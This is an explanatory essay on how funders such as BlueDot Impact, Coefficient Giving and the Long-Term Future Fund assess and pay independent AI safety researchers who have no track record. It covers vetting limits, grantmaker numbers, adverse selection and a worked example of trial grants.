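# Funding independent AI safety researchers who have no track record

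## Independent AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. A central part is alignment research, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, without causing harm and with humans still able to supervise and control them. Some researchers run experiments on existing models, while others use mathematics or philosophy. A related branch, AI governance, deals with laws, treaties and company policy.

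Most people who do AI safety research for a living have an employer. The career guide *AI safety technical research career review* lists jobs at major AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and warns that they can be very hard to get. Independent researchers have no employer or university paying for their research, so in practice they are self-employed, as one of them explains in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. That researcher, then 29, expected to earn about $90,000 that year, set the research agenda alone, spent about a day on each grant application and typically had a decision in about a month. The post recommends this way of life, but the researcher had already obtained funding when writing it.

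People become independent researchers for several reasons. Some live far from the few cities where the organisations are based and cannot get a visa to move there. Some have an idea that no existing group is pursuing. Others applied for jobs and did not get one. Some want to find out whether the work suits them. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes a newcomer's two months of moving between subfields, spending a week or two on an open problem in each. A funder cannot easily tell these people apart from their applications, because someone with an idea ahead of the field may send in much the same proposal as someone whom every employer has turned down.

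### What counts as a track record

A track record is past work that a funder can check. In most sciences that means journal articles, but the standard is looser in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their own work largely outside academia. A good post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion happens, can therefore serve some of the purposes of a paper.

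The evidence funders accept typically includes papers and substantial posts, code or experiments that other people can run, a completed grant or fellowship, a reference from someone the funder trusts, and sometimes achievements in another field. The training organisation BlueDot Impact gives grants to people moving into the field, and its *Career Transition Grants* lists research, writing, technical work, policy work, organising, professional achievements and "strong analogous work". MATS, a programme that places newcomers with mentors, has a more conventional list for one of its openings, for a junior grantmaker. Its *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists co-authored papers, a relevant education, earlier mentorship programmes and work at a technical AI safety organisation, though generalists need less of this.

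Some credentials are much harder to get than others. A co-authored paper takes months of work and requires a co-author. Applicants who already know people in the field can get a reference with almost no effort, but those who know nobody may have no way to get one. Earlier fellowships count partly because someone else has already vetted the applicant, so being selected once helps with every later application.

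### What a grant to an individual pays for

Grants to individuals come in three main kinds, and a funder asks something different of each.

A research project grant pays for a result, so the funder has to judge whether the result is worth having and whether the applicant can achieve it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered such grants through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which the funder aimed to answer within two weeks. Strong applicants then wrote a full proposal.

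A career transition grant pays for a person's time while they move into the field, in the hope that they will contribute after the grant ends. BlueDot's grants range from $20,000 to $200,000, and it has awarded 84 of them, totaling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 on average. Grantees work on the transition full-time, send brief weekly updates and return any unspent money when they find a full-time role. BlueDot generally does not pay for master's degrees or doctorates. It expects plans to change, but it asks applicants for a serious hypothesis about how they might contribute and a way to test it.

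A fellowship is a paid, selective programme lasting some months in which newcomers do research, usually under a mentor. Fellows get money, supervision and colleagues, but must accept the programme's dates and, to a large extent, its choice of subjects. Selectors mostly need to know whether an applicant would do well with help.

Actual requests mix career transitions with research projects. On Manifund, a website where people post funding proposals in public, one applicant with a background in econometrics and data on organised crime asked for six months of support, while also studying for a degree, to work through a self-directed curriculum in empirical alignment and finish a "concrete, legible output". This is a career transition that includes a small research project, largely to produce evidence of the applicant's ability. Presenting the same six months as a research project would make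 the request harder to justify, because newcomers' first projects seldom yield important results.

### The circular problem

Researchers need past work to get funding, and someone must pay for the time it takes to produce. At first this is usually the applicant, who lives on savings or does the research in the evenings after another job. Their runway, meaning how long they can do this before needing other income, has little to do with research ability. An applicant with a year's savings will have more evidence to show a funder than an equally able applicant with a month's.

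*Some advice on independent research* describes a related difficulty. Working alone requires a person to set an agenda, keep to it and correct their own mistakes, which people in doctoral programmes or industry teams learn from mentors. Institutions often want to hire people who already have these skills, and people who lack them are badly placed to learn them alone. The post calls this a "perceived paradox". The word "perceived" is right for skilled researchers, who may have reasons to work independently, such as a nationality that bars them from a job or an agenda that no employer wants. The difficulty for unskilled beginners seems harder to answer.

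Some funders have made it easier to get a grant without a track record. BlueDot's career transition grants can be used to build evidence that one can contribute at a higher level, which amounts to paying for a track record. Applicants can also skip the work sample if they explain what other evidence BlueDot should use. But the first criterion is evidence that the applicant is already moving into the field, and intending to enter it is not enough. BlueDot also offers smaller *Rapid Grants* of up to $20,000, which can cover living costs and take 15 minutes to apply for. The average award is a little over $3,000, enough for a few weeks of one person's time in most rich countries. BlueDot says people who have taken its courses or are active in the community are more likely to succeed. A beginner can therefore get some money with fairly little evidence, but needs a good deal more evidence to get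 a year's living costs.

### Four stages of delay

The time between deciding to do AI safety research and receiving a first payment has four stages:

1. Learning the field: reading and practising enough to know which problems are open and what others have tried.
2. Producing something checkable: turning that knowledge into a post, a paper, a piece of code or an experiment that a stranger can assess.
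3. Waiting for a decision: the time from sending an application to hearing yes or no.
4. Waiting for the money: the time from a yes to a payment in the researcher's account.

The applicant bears the cost of all four stages. Funders directly control only the wait for a decision and the wait for the money, and dates and figures exist for both. The evidence on learning and producing is mostly individual cases, such as the two-month trial and the six-month plan above, and two cases are too few to give a meaningful average.

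Decision times vary widely. The Long-Term Future Fund, a main source of small grants to individuals until it closed in August 2026, had a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, as Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported. Coefficient Giving aimed for six weeks in its career transition programme, which has since moved to BlueDot. BlueDot now takes about five days to decide on a rapid grant and about two weeks to decide on a career transition grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is slower. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, the fund's main 2026 round closed on 22 April and the recommendations came out more than five months later, on 30 September. The fund also makes faster grants ahead of its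 rounds.

Researchers may have to take further steps to receive a grant after it is approved. BlueDot pays a rapid grant as a lump sum after the recipient submits a claim and BlueDot makes any checks it needs. It cannot send money to 23 countries, including India and China, so researchers there may be unable to use this route even if they have the right evidence. Larger funders add other steps. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) appeared, $18.42 million of the $34.33 million recommended was still awaiting distribution, and a further $8.83 million depended on recipients raising matching donations. The announcement lists three individuals as recipients, with grants totalling $690,000, and each grant went to a charity acting as fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered organisation that receives and pays out a grant for someone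 who has no legal entity. A newcomer may well not have a sponsor or know that they exist.

The recent gains in speed therefore help a beginner less than they seem to. If learning and producing take half a year, cutting the time for a decision from six weeks to two shortens the whole process by about an eighth. A faster decision matters more to someone whose money is about to run out, and to anyone on short grants, who must repeat the last two stages at every renewal.

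### How much money there is, and where it goes

The field is not short of money overall. The table gives Manifund's estimates, as of 1 November 2026, of what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The last column shows which funders accept general applications, rather than finding grantees themselves or inviting proposals on set subjects.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | General applications |
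|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not listed | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | not listed | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | not listed | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | not listed | $40M | No |
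| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | few | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | not listed | about $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (in 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | Yes |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough because several entries are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another, as Coefficient Giving does with BlueDot. The table also omits AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and government programmes such as UK AISI's Alignment Project, which has £27 million from public and private backers.

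Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder, however the money is counted. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. The 2025 figure is lower than Manifund's because Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, which cover slightly different work.

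Three funders in the table, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, specialise in small grants to individuals and new projects. Together they gave about $7 million in 2025, or 1.3% of the total, and expect to give about $23 million in 2026, or 1.2%. Lightcone Commons and the GTR AI Safety Fund, both new in 2026, also accept individuals, but even if all the money they expect to give went to individuals, the 2026 share would reach only about 4%. The true share going to individuals could be lower than these estimates, because Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund also support organisations, or higher, because the large funders pay for fellowships for individuals.

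Grant sizes show the same gap. Coefficient Giving's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's was about $390,000, compared with roughly $58,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund and $41,000 on Manifund. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, to scale up alignment research. The Long-Term Future Fund gave just under $35 million in its whole existence, across more than 820 grants. Small grants take more of grantmakers' scarce time per dollar than large ones do.

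Some of the new funding is closed to independent researchers. The $5 million Mercor AI Safety Fund, which the company Mercor announced in September 2026, pays only institutions, and AI Forge, a joint programme of two American government agencies, funds university-led research. Coefficient Giving directs outsiders to introductory programmes such as BlueDot's, to jobs at the organisations it supports, and to Project Tailwind. Project Tailwind is its call for people who want to found new organisations, and funding starts at $200,000. Someone who wants $30,000 to spend six months on a first piece of research would now apply to BlueDot, which took over Coefficient Giving's career transition programme in September 2026, along with a grant to support it.

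## Why funders turn down applicants they cannot assess

Far more people want to do AI safety research than are paid to do it, although the field has plenty of money. One explanation is that funders cannot tell which applicants would do good work. People in the field call assessing applicants "vetting", and since 2019 they have disagreed about whether a shortage of it keeps good applicants unfunded.

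### The argument that vetting is scarce

The debate started with *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019), a post about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money for AI safety. The post pointed out that EA donors had billions of dollars, while many capable people had failed to get EA jobs. The author guessed that 10 to 20 new organisations would gladly use the money to employ these people. Grantmakers may have assessed these organisations and decided they weren't good enough, or they may have had no time to assess them and played safe by funding established organisations instead. The author suspected some of both, but thought the lack of time was causing a lot of the problem.

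The evidence was mostly two anecdotes. In the first, a funder interviewed a start-up and then turned it down, explaining that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied more on references. In the second, a start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and at one point admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. The post also cited a round of grants that had gone entirely to established organisations, but a commenter pointed out that the two rounds since then had included newer projects. This is thin evidence for such a broad claim, but better evidence is hard to get because the people who know most about refusals still need the funders' goodwill, which is why the author at first posted anonymously.

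Several grantmakers replied in the comments. Denise Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build up the effective altruism movement, and had just run its first open application round. She got fewer applications than she expected and had time to vet more. She funded about a quarter of the applications and was reasonably confident that about half fell short. The remaining quarter were borderline, and looking into them further usually didn't change her view. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per round. In her area, good projects were scarcer than time to vet them, though she said other areas differed.

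Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, broadly agreed with the post. She said funders had already made some of the easy grants, and each further one took more work, such as vetting unknown applicants, advising inexperienced teams or sharpening a vague idea. She suspected that lowering the bar for funding would be bad for the world but could not easily explain why. Jan Kulveit, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the shortage was of time from the senior experts whom grantmakers have to consult, so hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect. Another commenter doubted this because venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in a field but still manage to pick companies, largely by judging the founders.

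Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, has since agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back, but he was also surprised at how few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants his team found when it looked for missed opportunities. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from the same organisation (now Coefficient Giving), reports no promising applications for most of the activities the funder wants to support.

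I believe these reports, but they are weak evidence about newcomers. Somebody has already spent time developing a shovel-ready project, often with someone else's money. A second look at a person with no past work will rarely change a first impression, because there is little more to look at.

### Weak and strong vetting

How much vetting a funder needs depends on its bar. A funder willing to pay almost anyone needs hardly any, while one with an extremely high bar could vet forever and still not be satisfied. *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021) starts from a funder between these extremes. It would waste money if it paid everyone who asked, so it looks at credentials, reads earlier work and asks outside experts about the project and the person. The post uses "cred" for what an applicant needs to pass these checks. People without cred may be able to show their ability in other ways, but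 interpreting that evidence and comparing it with other applications takes time the funder usually doesn't have, so it turns them down.

The post calls this weak vetting and gives a one-hour interview as an example. Strong vetting would mean talking with the applicant at length every day for a week, or spending four days assessing whether the plan is feasible and then discussing possible changes. Once the grant began, the funder would follow up every week and have someone ready to step in if the project went wrong. A funder that knew its applicants this well would depend much less on cred, but it could abuse that knowledge to protect established interests. It would also start to resemble a research organisation, which is roughly how fellowships solve the problem.

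Weak vetting also limits how fast the field can grow. If only people with credibility can found a research group, new founders have to come from existing groups, where they build a reputation through good work before leaving. Those groups can take on only as many beginners as they can supervise.

*What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) points out that an applicant has to diagnose what the field needs, design a project to meet that need and put themselves forward to carry it out, and the grantmaker has to judge all of this from a single application. A newcomer may be a capable researcher with a poor sense of what the field needs. The grantmaker usually turns the application down, and neither side learns which part was the problem.

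Strong vetting is expensive, and *How to turn money into AI safety?* suggests that funders might do better to lower their standards for small grants. It argues that, as with a share portfolio, many risky grants are acceptable as long as they don't all fail together. How far funders can lower their standards depends on whether weak vetting can still separate genuine applicants from frauds, which the post leaves open. One commenter was not very worried about fraud and thought that requiring a pay cut would deter most people who applied only for the money.

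### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 1,000 unknown people apply and 100 of them would do useful work if funded. A quick reading of the application passes 70% of those 100 and 20% of the other 900. A check of past work passes 60% of the first group and 5% of the second. If the funder instead gives each applicant a $10,000 trial grant and judges the result, 80% of the first group and 25% of the second pass.

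| Applicants | Would do useful work | Would not | Chance of useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applies | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass the quick reading | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Pass the reading and a check of past work | 42 | 9 | 82% |
| Pass the reading and a trial grant | 56 | 45 | 55% |

Suppose the funder requires a 40% chance of useful work. Anyone who passes both the reading and the check of past work is well above this threshold. Newcomers have no past work to check, so even those who pass the reading stay at 28%, and the funder rejects them all. If all 1,000 applicants are newcomers, the 250 who pass the reading include 70 who would have done useful work. The funder has made no error of reasoning and may know that it is turning good people away, but it can't tell which applicants they are.

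The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. The applicants start at odds of 1 to 9, and passing a test multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two pass rates. The quick reading has a ratio of 3.5, which gives odds of 3.5 to 9, or 28%. The check of past work has a ratio of 12, and the trial grant has a ratio of 3.2. Getting from 28% to 40% takes a ratio of only about 1.7, so even a fairly weak source of further evidence would be enough.

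The trial grants cost $2.5 million for 250 people, of whom 101 pass, or about $24,750 for each person who passes. If each of those 101 then gets a further $60,000, close to the average BlueDot career transition grant, the total is about $8.6 million for 56 useful researchers, or $153,000 each. Giving all 250 people $60,000 without a trial would cost $15 million for 70 useful researchers, or $214,000 each. The trial lowers the cost per useful researcher, but 14 of the 70 useful researchers fail it.

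The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so that among people who would do useful work, passing the reading makes someone no more likely to pass the trial, and likewise among those who would not. This is probably too generous, because some people who write persuasively but do poor research might pass both tests, so the true figure after a trial is probably below 55%. The funder also has to judge 250 trial results, but this is far less work for grantmakers than strong vetting. Spending four days on each of the 250 would take 1,000 working days, or more than four years of one person's time.

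A 2021 comment by the writer of *EA is vetting-constrained* proposed something similar. Funders would give first grants liberally but keep them short, talk to the grantee at the end of each period, and stop paying once they no longer believed in the project. The idea came from the writer's own project, which someone had funded this way, with a conversation of about an hour each month, and had eventually stopped funding. The writer was grateful for the clear signal, because the project might otherwise have dragged on.

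### Adverse selection

So far the example has assumed a single funder. When there are several, an application that reaches one of them may already have been rejected by another. The applications a funder receives tend to be worse than average when other funders have already taken better ones. This is called adverse selection.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund published an anonymised list of cases as a warning to new funders. One academic proposed what looked like a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told the manager that it was common there. Another application was full of buzzwords and had endorsements from people in the community, but the fund's managers couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary research to make AI more capable. Some applicants had received earlier grants and produced mediocre work, or had produced nothing and not explained why. The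 list also includes warnings from another funder about a project leader's competence, and credible evidence of plagiarism and faked data. Other funders later paid for many of these projects. Several donors told the fund that they had backed a project because they were confident the fund would too, but in some cases the fund had already turned the project down.

The manager did not claim that the fund was always right. In one case, the manager tried to look into minor worries about an applicant and found that another funder had already paid without the same checks. As far as the manager could later tell, none of the worries came true. Most refusals were less dramatic than the list suggests. The fund usually turned applicants down because the expected results did not justify the cost.

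A second funder therefore has to guess what an earlier refusal means. In the worked example, suppose that all 250 people who pass the quick reading have past work to check, and that 199 fail the check. Only 28 of those 199, or 14%, would do useful work. A newcomer with nothing to check still has a 28% chance of doing useful work, but the second funder sees the same refusal in both cases. If it assumes that every refusal followed a failed check, it will put the newcomer's chance at half its true value.

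Eight of the published cases concern a particular applicant, and in six of those the worry was about something in the applicant's past. Newcomers to the field have usually not had the chance to waste a grant, so the strongest reasons for fearing adverse selection apply less to them.

The manager gave several reasons for not publishing why each applicant was refused. Some of the information is private, writing it up takes time, and the prospect of public criticism might deter applicants. Funders might also give too much weight to one another's subjective opinions. Grantmakers do share some warnings privately, but one commenter objected that, compared with publishing the reasons, this arguably gives applicants more to fear and makes it easier for subjective opinions to end up being treated as fact.

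How much a funder should worry about bad grants depends on how much harm they can do. A commenter from Manifund compared grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where one huge success can pay for 99 failures, and gave two illustrative sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about nothing, for a total of +600. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, for a total of −1,000. Careful filtering matters much more in the second set. Someone leading a public campaign or handling dangerous information might belong in that set, but someone spending six months learning to run experiments almost certainly does not, which is one reason to apply a lighter standard to beginners.

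### Deference between funders

Funders that can't assess an applicant may rely on the opinion of a funder that can. This is sensible if the other funder has actually assessed the applicant. But in the second anecdote from 2019, three funders deferred to a fourth that had not found the time to do so, and its backlog held up the start-up at all four. One participant in the later discussion of adverse selection had heard funders reason that if a project fell within the Long-Term Future Fund's remit but had no money from it, something was probably wrong with the project. A newcomer whom the fund had refused for lack of evidence would then look worse to other funders, even though nobody had learned anything new about them.

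Suppose each of four funders has a 30% chance of approving an unusual but good project. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 76%. If three of them follow the fourth, it is 30%. Independent decisions also make harmful projects more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving one, the chance that at least one of the four does so is 19%. Deference is therefore a reasonable precaution against projects that could do serious damage, but it leaves too many good projects unfunded when the worst outcome is a few wasted months.

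One possible remedy is for funders to share applications. The organisers of a group of small donors spent about five months trying to discuss this with EA Grants, another funder, because they wanted to see proposals it had not funded. They met the objection that a funder will not want to help a project get money elsewhere after rejecting it as not worth funding. One of the organisers replied that this assumes funders are good at spotting failures in advance, when even experienced venture capital firms regularly turn down companies that later become worth billions.

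### Whether money or rejection distorts research more

The worked example also assumes that pass rates stay fixed, but applicants learn what funders like. A commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety?* argued that this makes it dangerous to spend large sums quickly. AI safety researchers don't yet agree on how to frame the problem, so funders can't say precisely what they want. The more funders spend, the more they will reward people for looking good to the decision-makers. The commenter was happy with small grants to many different teams at the scale funders were then making them, and expected trouble only if funders greatly expanded the practice.

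Another commenter replied that scarce money is worse, because each rejection makes applicants a little less idealistic, and they start to wonder whether they should work on whatever grantmakers seem to want. More funding means fewer rejections and so less of this pressure. If everyone had a guaranteed basic income, researchers could work on what they thought best.

Neither commenter had data, but the discussions contain a little testimony. An independent researcher with funding for a year or two said that larger educational projects to build up the field might be the most important thing to do, but held back from them for fear that having less research to show would get the next application rejected. In support of the opposite view, *EA is vetting-constrained* reports a prominent grantmaker's remark that people used to describe whatever they were already doing as EA to get money for it.

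The reply is most convincing if the same people apply however much money there is. If bigger budgets attract many new applicants, funders may have to reject just as many as before. But I find the reply more convincing for small first grants. A few thousand dollars won't tempt many people who could earn more elsewhere, and a beginner who has been refused several times has good reason to imitate the last project that got funded.

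Refusals also tend to contain very little information, so applicants may not even know what to imitate. In 2021 an applicant who wrote *EA is vetting-constrained* expected a 20% chance of getting a grant and was refused without explanation. Because the applicant already thought a refusal likely, it conveyed only about 0.3 bits of information, less than the result of a coin toss. The applicant suspected that people close to grantmakers get funded more often partly because they can find out what grantmakers want.

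### How many grantmakers there are

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Counting programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises the figure to perhaps 70 to 90. Some teams have grown quickly, with Longview Philanthropy going from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripling over the same period.

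If 30 to 60 grantmakers split the $1.85 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026, each has to give away roughly $30 million to $60 million. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $58,000, giving away even $30 million would take more than 500 grants a year, or over two every working day. Most grantmakers would also have to read several applications for each one they approved. Nobody could do this carefully, so large funders have a strong reason to avoid small grants to individuals, however good the applicants are.

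Hazell had recently left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years on its AI governance team, where he regularly saw proposals that might well have met its bar for funding. Some were turned down and others waited too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who worked there, made the same complaint in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He wrote that when Coefficient Giving hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. His post was a job advertisement and Hazell's was partly a recruitment pitch, so both call for some caution, but both men had seen the applications.

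The comments on Muehlhauser's post were sceptical. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety, or 28 for each of about 50 grantmakers. Many of the 1,400 work at companies or in government and need no grant, so he thought the grantmakers should be able to cope. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that it was more useful to count the people who could work in the field if someone funded them. I think this is right, because Abramovitch's ratio leaves out newcomers. Abramovitch was not persuaded, since a generous count of people who could work in the field might include nearly everyone alive.

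Scott Alexander, a writer who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't copy that fund, which hires people for a month or two and moves millions of dollars on their advice. Muehlhauser replied that his team was putting more effort into deciding what the field lacked and finding founders to supply it, which takes far more time than responding to applications. Coefficient Giving had already closed a request for AI governance proposals to free staff for this work. New grantmakers there may therefore do little for unknown applicants. Aaron Scher, another commenter, wanted much better evidence that seeking out founders works before anyone hired more people to do it.

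The problem that newcomers have with funders has a parallel in Coefficient Giving's hiring. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for these jobs because too few people had applied. According to a rejection email that one applicant posted, it eventually got more than 1,500 applications, and candidates with earlier exposure to the field stood out. Muehlhauser said it often hires people straight from university for the more general roles. A commenter pointed out that the people he gave as examples had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

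### What experience grantmakers have

Adding grantmakers helps only if they can judge applicants well. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of five major funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. One person had a decade of fundraising experience, three had spent a few years working at ordinary charities, and two had held brief, unrelated jobs in that sector. He argued that the funders therefore did not know standard methods, especially written scoring rules that tell applicants what earns points.

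He had a grievance, since several of these funders had refused his group and it had run out of money. But the funders saw a draft, and he reported that some corrected details but nothing they sent changed his main point. The replies I find most useful accept the gap and explain it. A Long-Term Future Fund manager wrote that very few competent people want to make grants full-time. Many will do about ten hours a week, but assessing a part-timer's judgement takes as long as assessing a full-timer's, and each part-timer does perhaps a quarter of a full-time employee's work. Another grantmaker, who worked on AI governance, said in 2026 that funders usually have to choose between inexperienced people who share their aims and experienced outsiders who may not, and that choosing the inexperienced people tends to turn out better.

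With written scoring rules, newcomers would know what to produce before applying, but a rule that gives points for past work would still give them none. A grantmaker's experience at a traditional foundation would not solve this either, unless it included judging people with very little to show.

The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund took a different view in 2026 of what the field lacks. He wrote that evaluators' time was not the largest bottleneck in giving away billions of dollars well. He was more concerned about the field's ability to notice important considerations that others had missed, and doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop this ability. But in the same statement he said that handling many small grants, as his fund mostly did, benefits greatly from people who can give it their full attention.

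## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

For most of its life, the Long-Term Future Fund had very few people who could give small grants their full attention, because most of its managers had other jobs, typically in research or running organisations, and read applications for a few hours a week. The fund was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds housed at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It took applications from anyone with a plan to improve humanity's long-term prospects, increasingly through work on AI safety. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000.

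### From occasional grants to open applications

In April 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund had over $1 million available but had made only one grant, of about $14,000, according to *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018). A year later it was running application rounds with deadlines. After one round had closed, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and took applications for another two weeks (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Some people who had missed the deadline could apply only because of this donation.

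According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), written by its departing chair, the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. It was then running three rounds a year. Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with rolling applications. This suited newcomers, who could apply when their savings ran low instead of waiting for the next round. EA Funds advertised grants from $1,000 to $500,000 for scholarships, career exploration, top-up pay for academics and much else.

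Applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023. That is more than a third of all the money it ever gave.

The number of people reading applications did not grow to match. In 2020 all the managers were volunteers. In 2023 they generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund, and Bergal thought the hours were falling. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh, who later led the Long-Term Future Fund as well.

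### From form to payment

Suppose that in early 2023 a recent graduate asks the Long-Term Future Fund for six months' pay to study how language models represent facts. The fund may reject the application without a full evaluation, which it calls a desk rejection. Otherwise, the chair assigns it to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who considers the likely benefits, the drawbacks and the cost, then scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may also score it, and the fund approves the grant if the average score is above its threshold.

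If the investigator gives the graduate 3.5 and another manager gives 2.0, the average is 2.75. That would have been enough for a grant in early 2023, when the threshold was 2.5, but not by August, when it was 2.9. Often there was no second score, because by 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications and the chair checked the result. Bergal said the fund's culture had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

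When managers disagreed about a grant, they voted. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the fund leaned towards funding a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. The fund thought one person's enthusiasm was a better sign of a potential big success than mild approval from everyone. This probably helped unusual applicants, because they needed to convince only one manager as long as nobody else strongly objected.

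The fund often aimed to pay new grantees about 70% of what they would earn in industry in the same place. For a graduate who could earn $120,000 a year, that is $84,000 a year, or $42,000 for six months. The fund would usually accept a request close to that figure. It was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so a newcomer who asked for too little might well be underfunded. The chair and the director of EA Funds also reviewed the amount.

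The charity that housed the fund had to make its own checks before paying an approved grant. These took time, and some grants were still unpaid when the fund published its reports. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the fund accepted 159 applications and paid out 141 grants. Some of the money went through a fiscal sponsor.

### How managers judged people with little past work

The fund's eligibility rules required evidence of the skills needed for the project, which could come from experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". Someone with no past work could therefore, in principle, qualify through the application alone. The managers' published explanations suggest that they usually wanted more, above all a reference. In 2019 the fund supported one researcher partly because "multiple people we trust" had recommended him, and a postdoctoral researcher partly because a trusted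 academic had a good impression of him (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

A 2023 grant shows how references could help applicants without an established research record. Four people who had worked together in the MATS fellowship asked for $167,480 to spend six months on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Thomas Larsen, the manager who assessed them, considered whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded and how likely the team was to succeed. He thought the method might slightly improve monitoring but would not fix the underlying problem, and he found the team's ideas reasonable but not amazing. He also worried that none of the four had an established research record, though they had published several papers. The fund made the grant after strong references from two researchers, one of whom had co-written the paper the team was building on, made Larsen "a lot more excited".

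Larsen relied more on a work sample when he assessed Joseph Bloom, who wanted $50,000 for six months of interpretability research (the study of what happens inside an AI model). Bloom had already found some of the internal mechanisms of a small model and written up the result. Larsen thought the write-up was solid and said it had changed some of his expectations. A referee said Bloom had been among the top three participants in a training course. Larsen thought people generally did better work in organisations and encouraged Bloom to apply to some, but the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one. In that case, paying him to work alone seemed the best option.

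Managers could not always judge the research themselves. Oliver Habryka supported a $100,000 grant for Vanessa Kosoy, an established theorist, although he had read little of her central work and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on good references and on her contributions to other discussions, which he thought showed a deep understanding of the alignment problem. A newcomer doing equally technical work is in a much worse position, because a manager who cannot follow the work has no other evidence to judge by.

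A small request could partly make up for a missing track record. Joshua Clymer had promoted AI safety but had never done a technical project in the field when he asked for $1,500 to rent computing power. The managers liked the idea because it was cheap and feasible, and he went on to publish a paper and a set of tests. The public grant list also shows people moving from small grants to larger ones. One recipient got $1,000 in July 2022 for three months of study, then $5,000 in February 2023 to work on an experiment that an established researcher had proposed.

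### Comparing grants with each other

Managers seldom calculated the value of a grant explicitly. One guessed that they did so for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had made estimates for whole classes of grants, such as those to independent researchers, and used rough rules for individual applications.

A third manager compared each application with a break-even grant, one only just worth its cost. If an application cost X times as much as the break-even grant, the manager asked whether C grants like the one requested would be better than X × C break-even grants, which would cost the same in total. C could be any number that made the comparison easy to picture.

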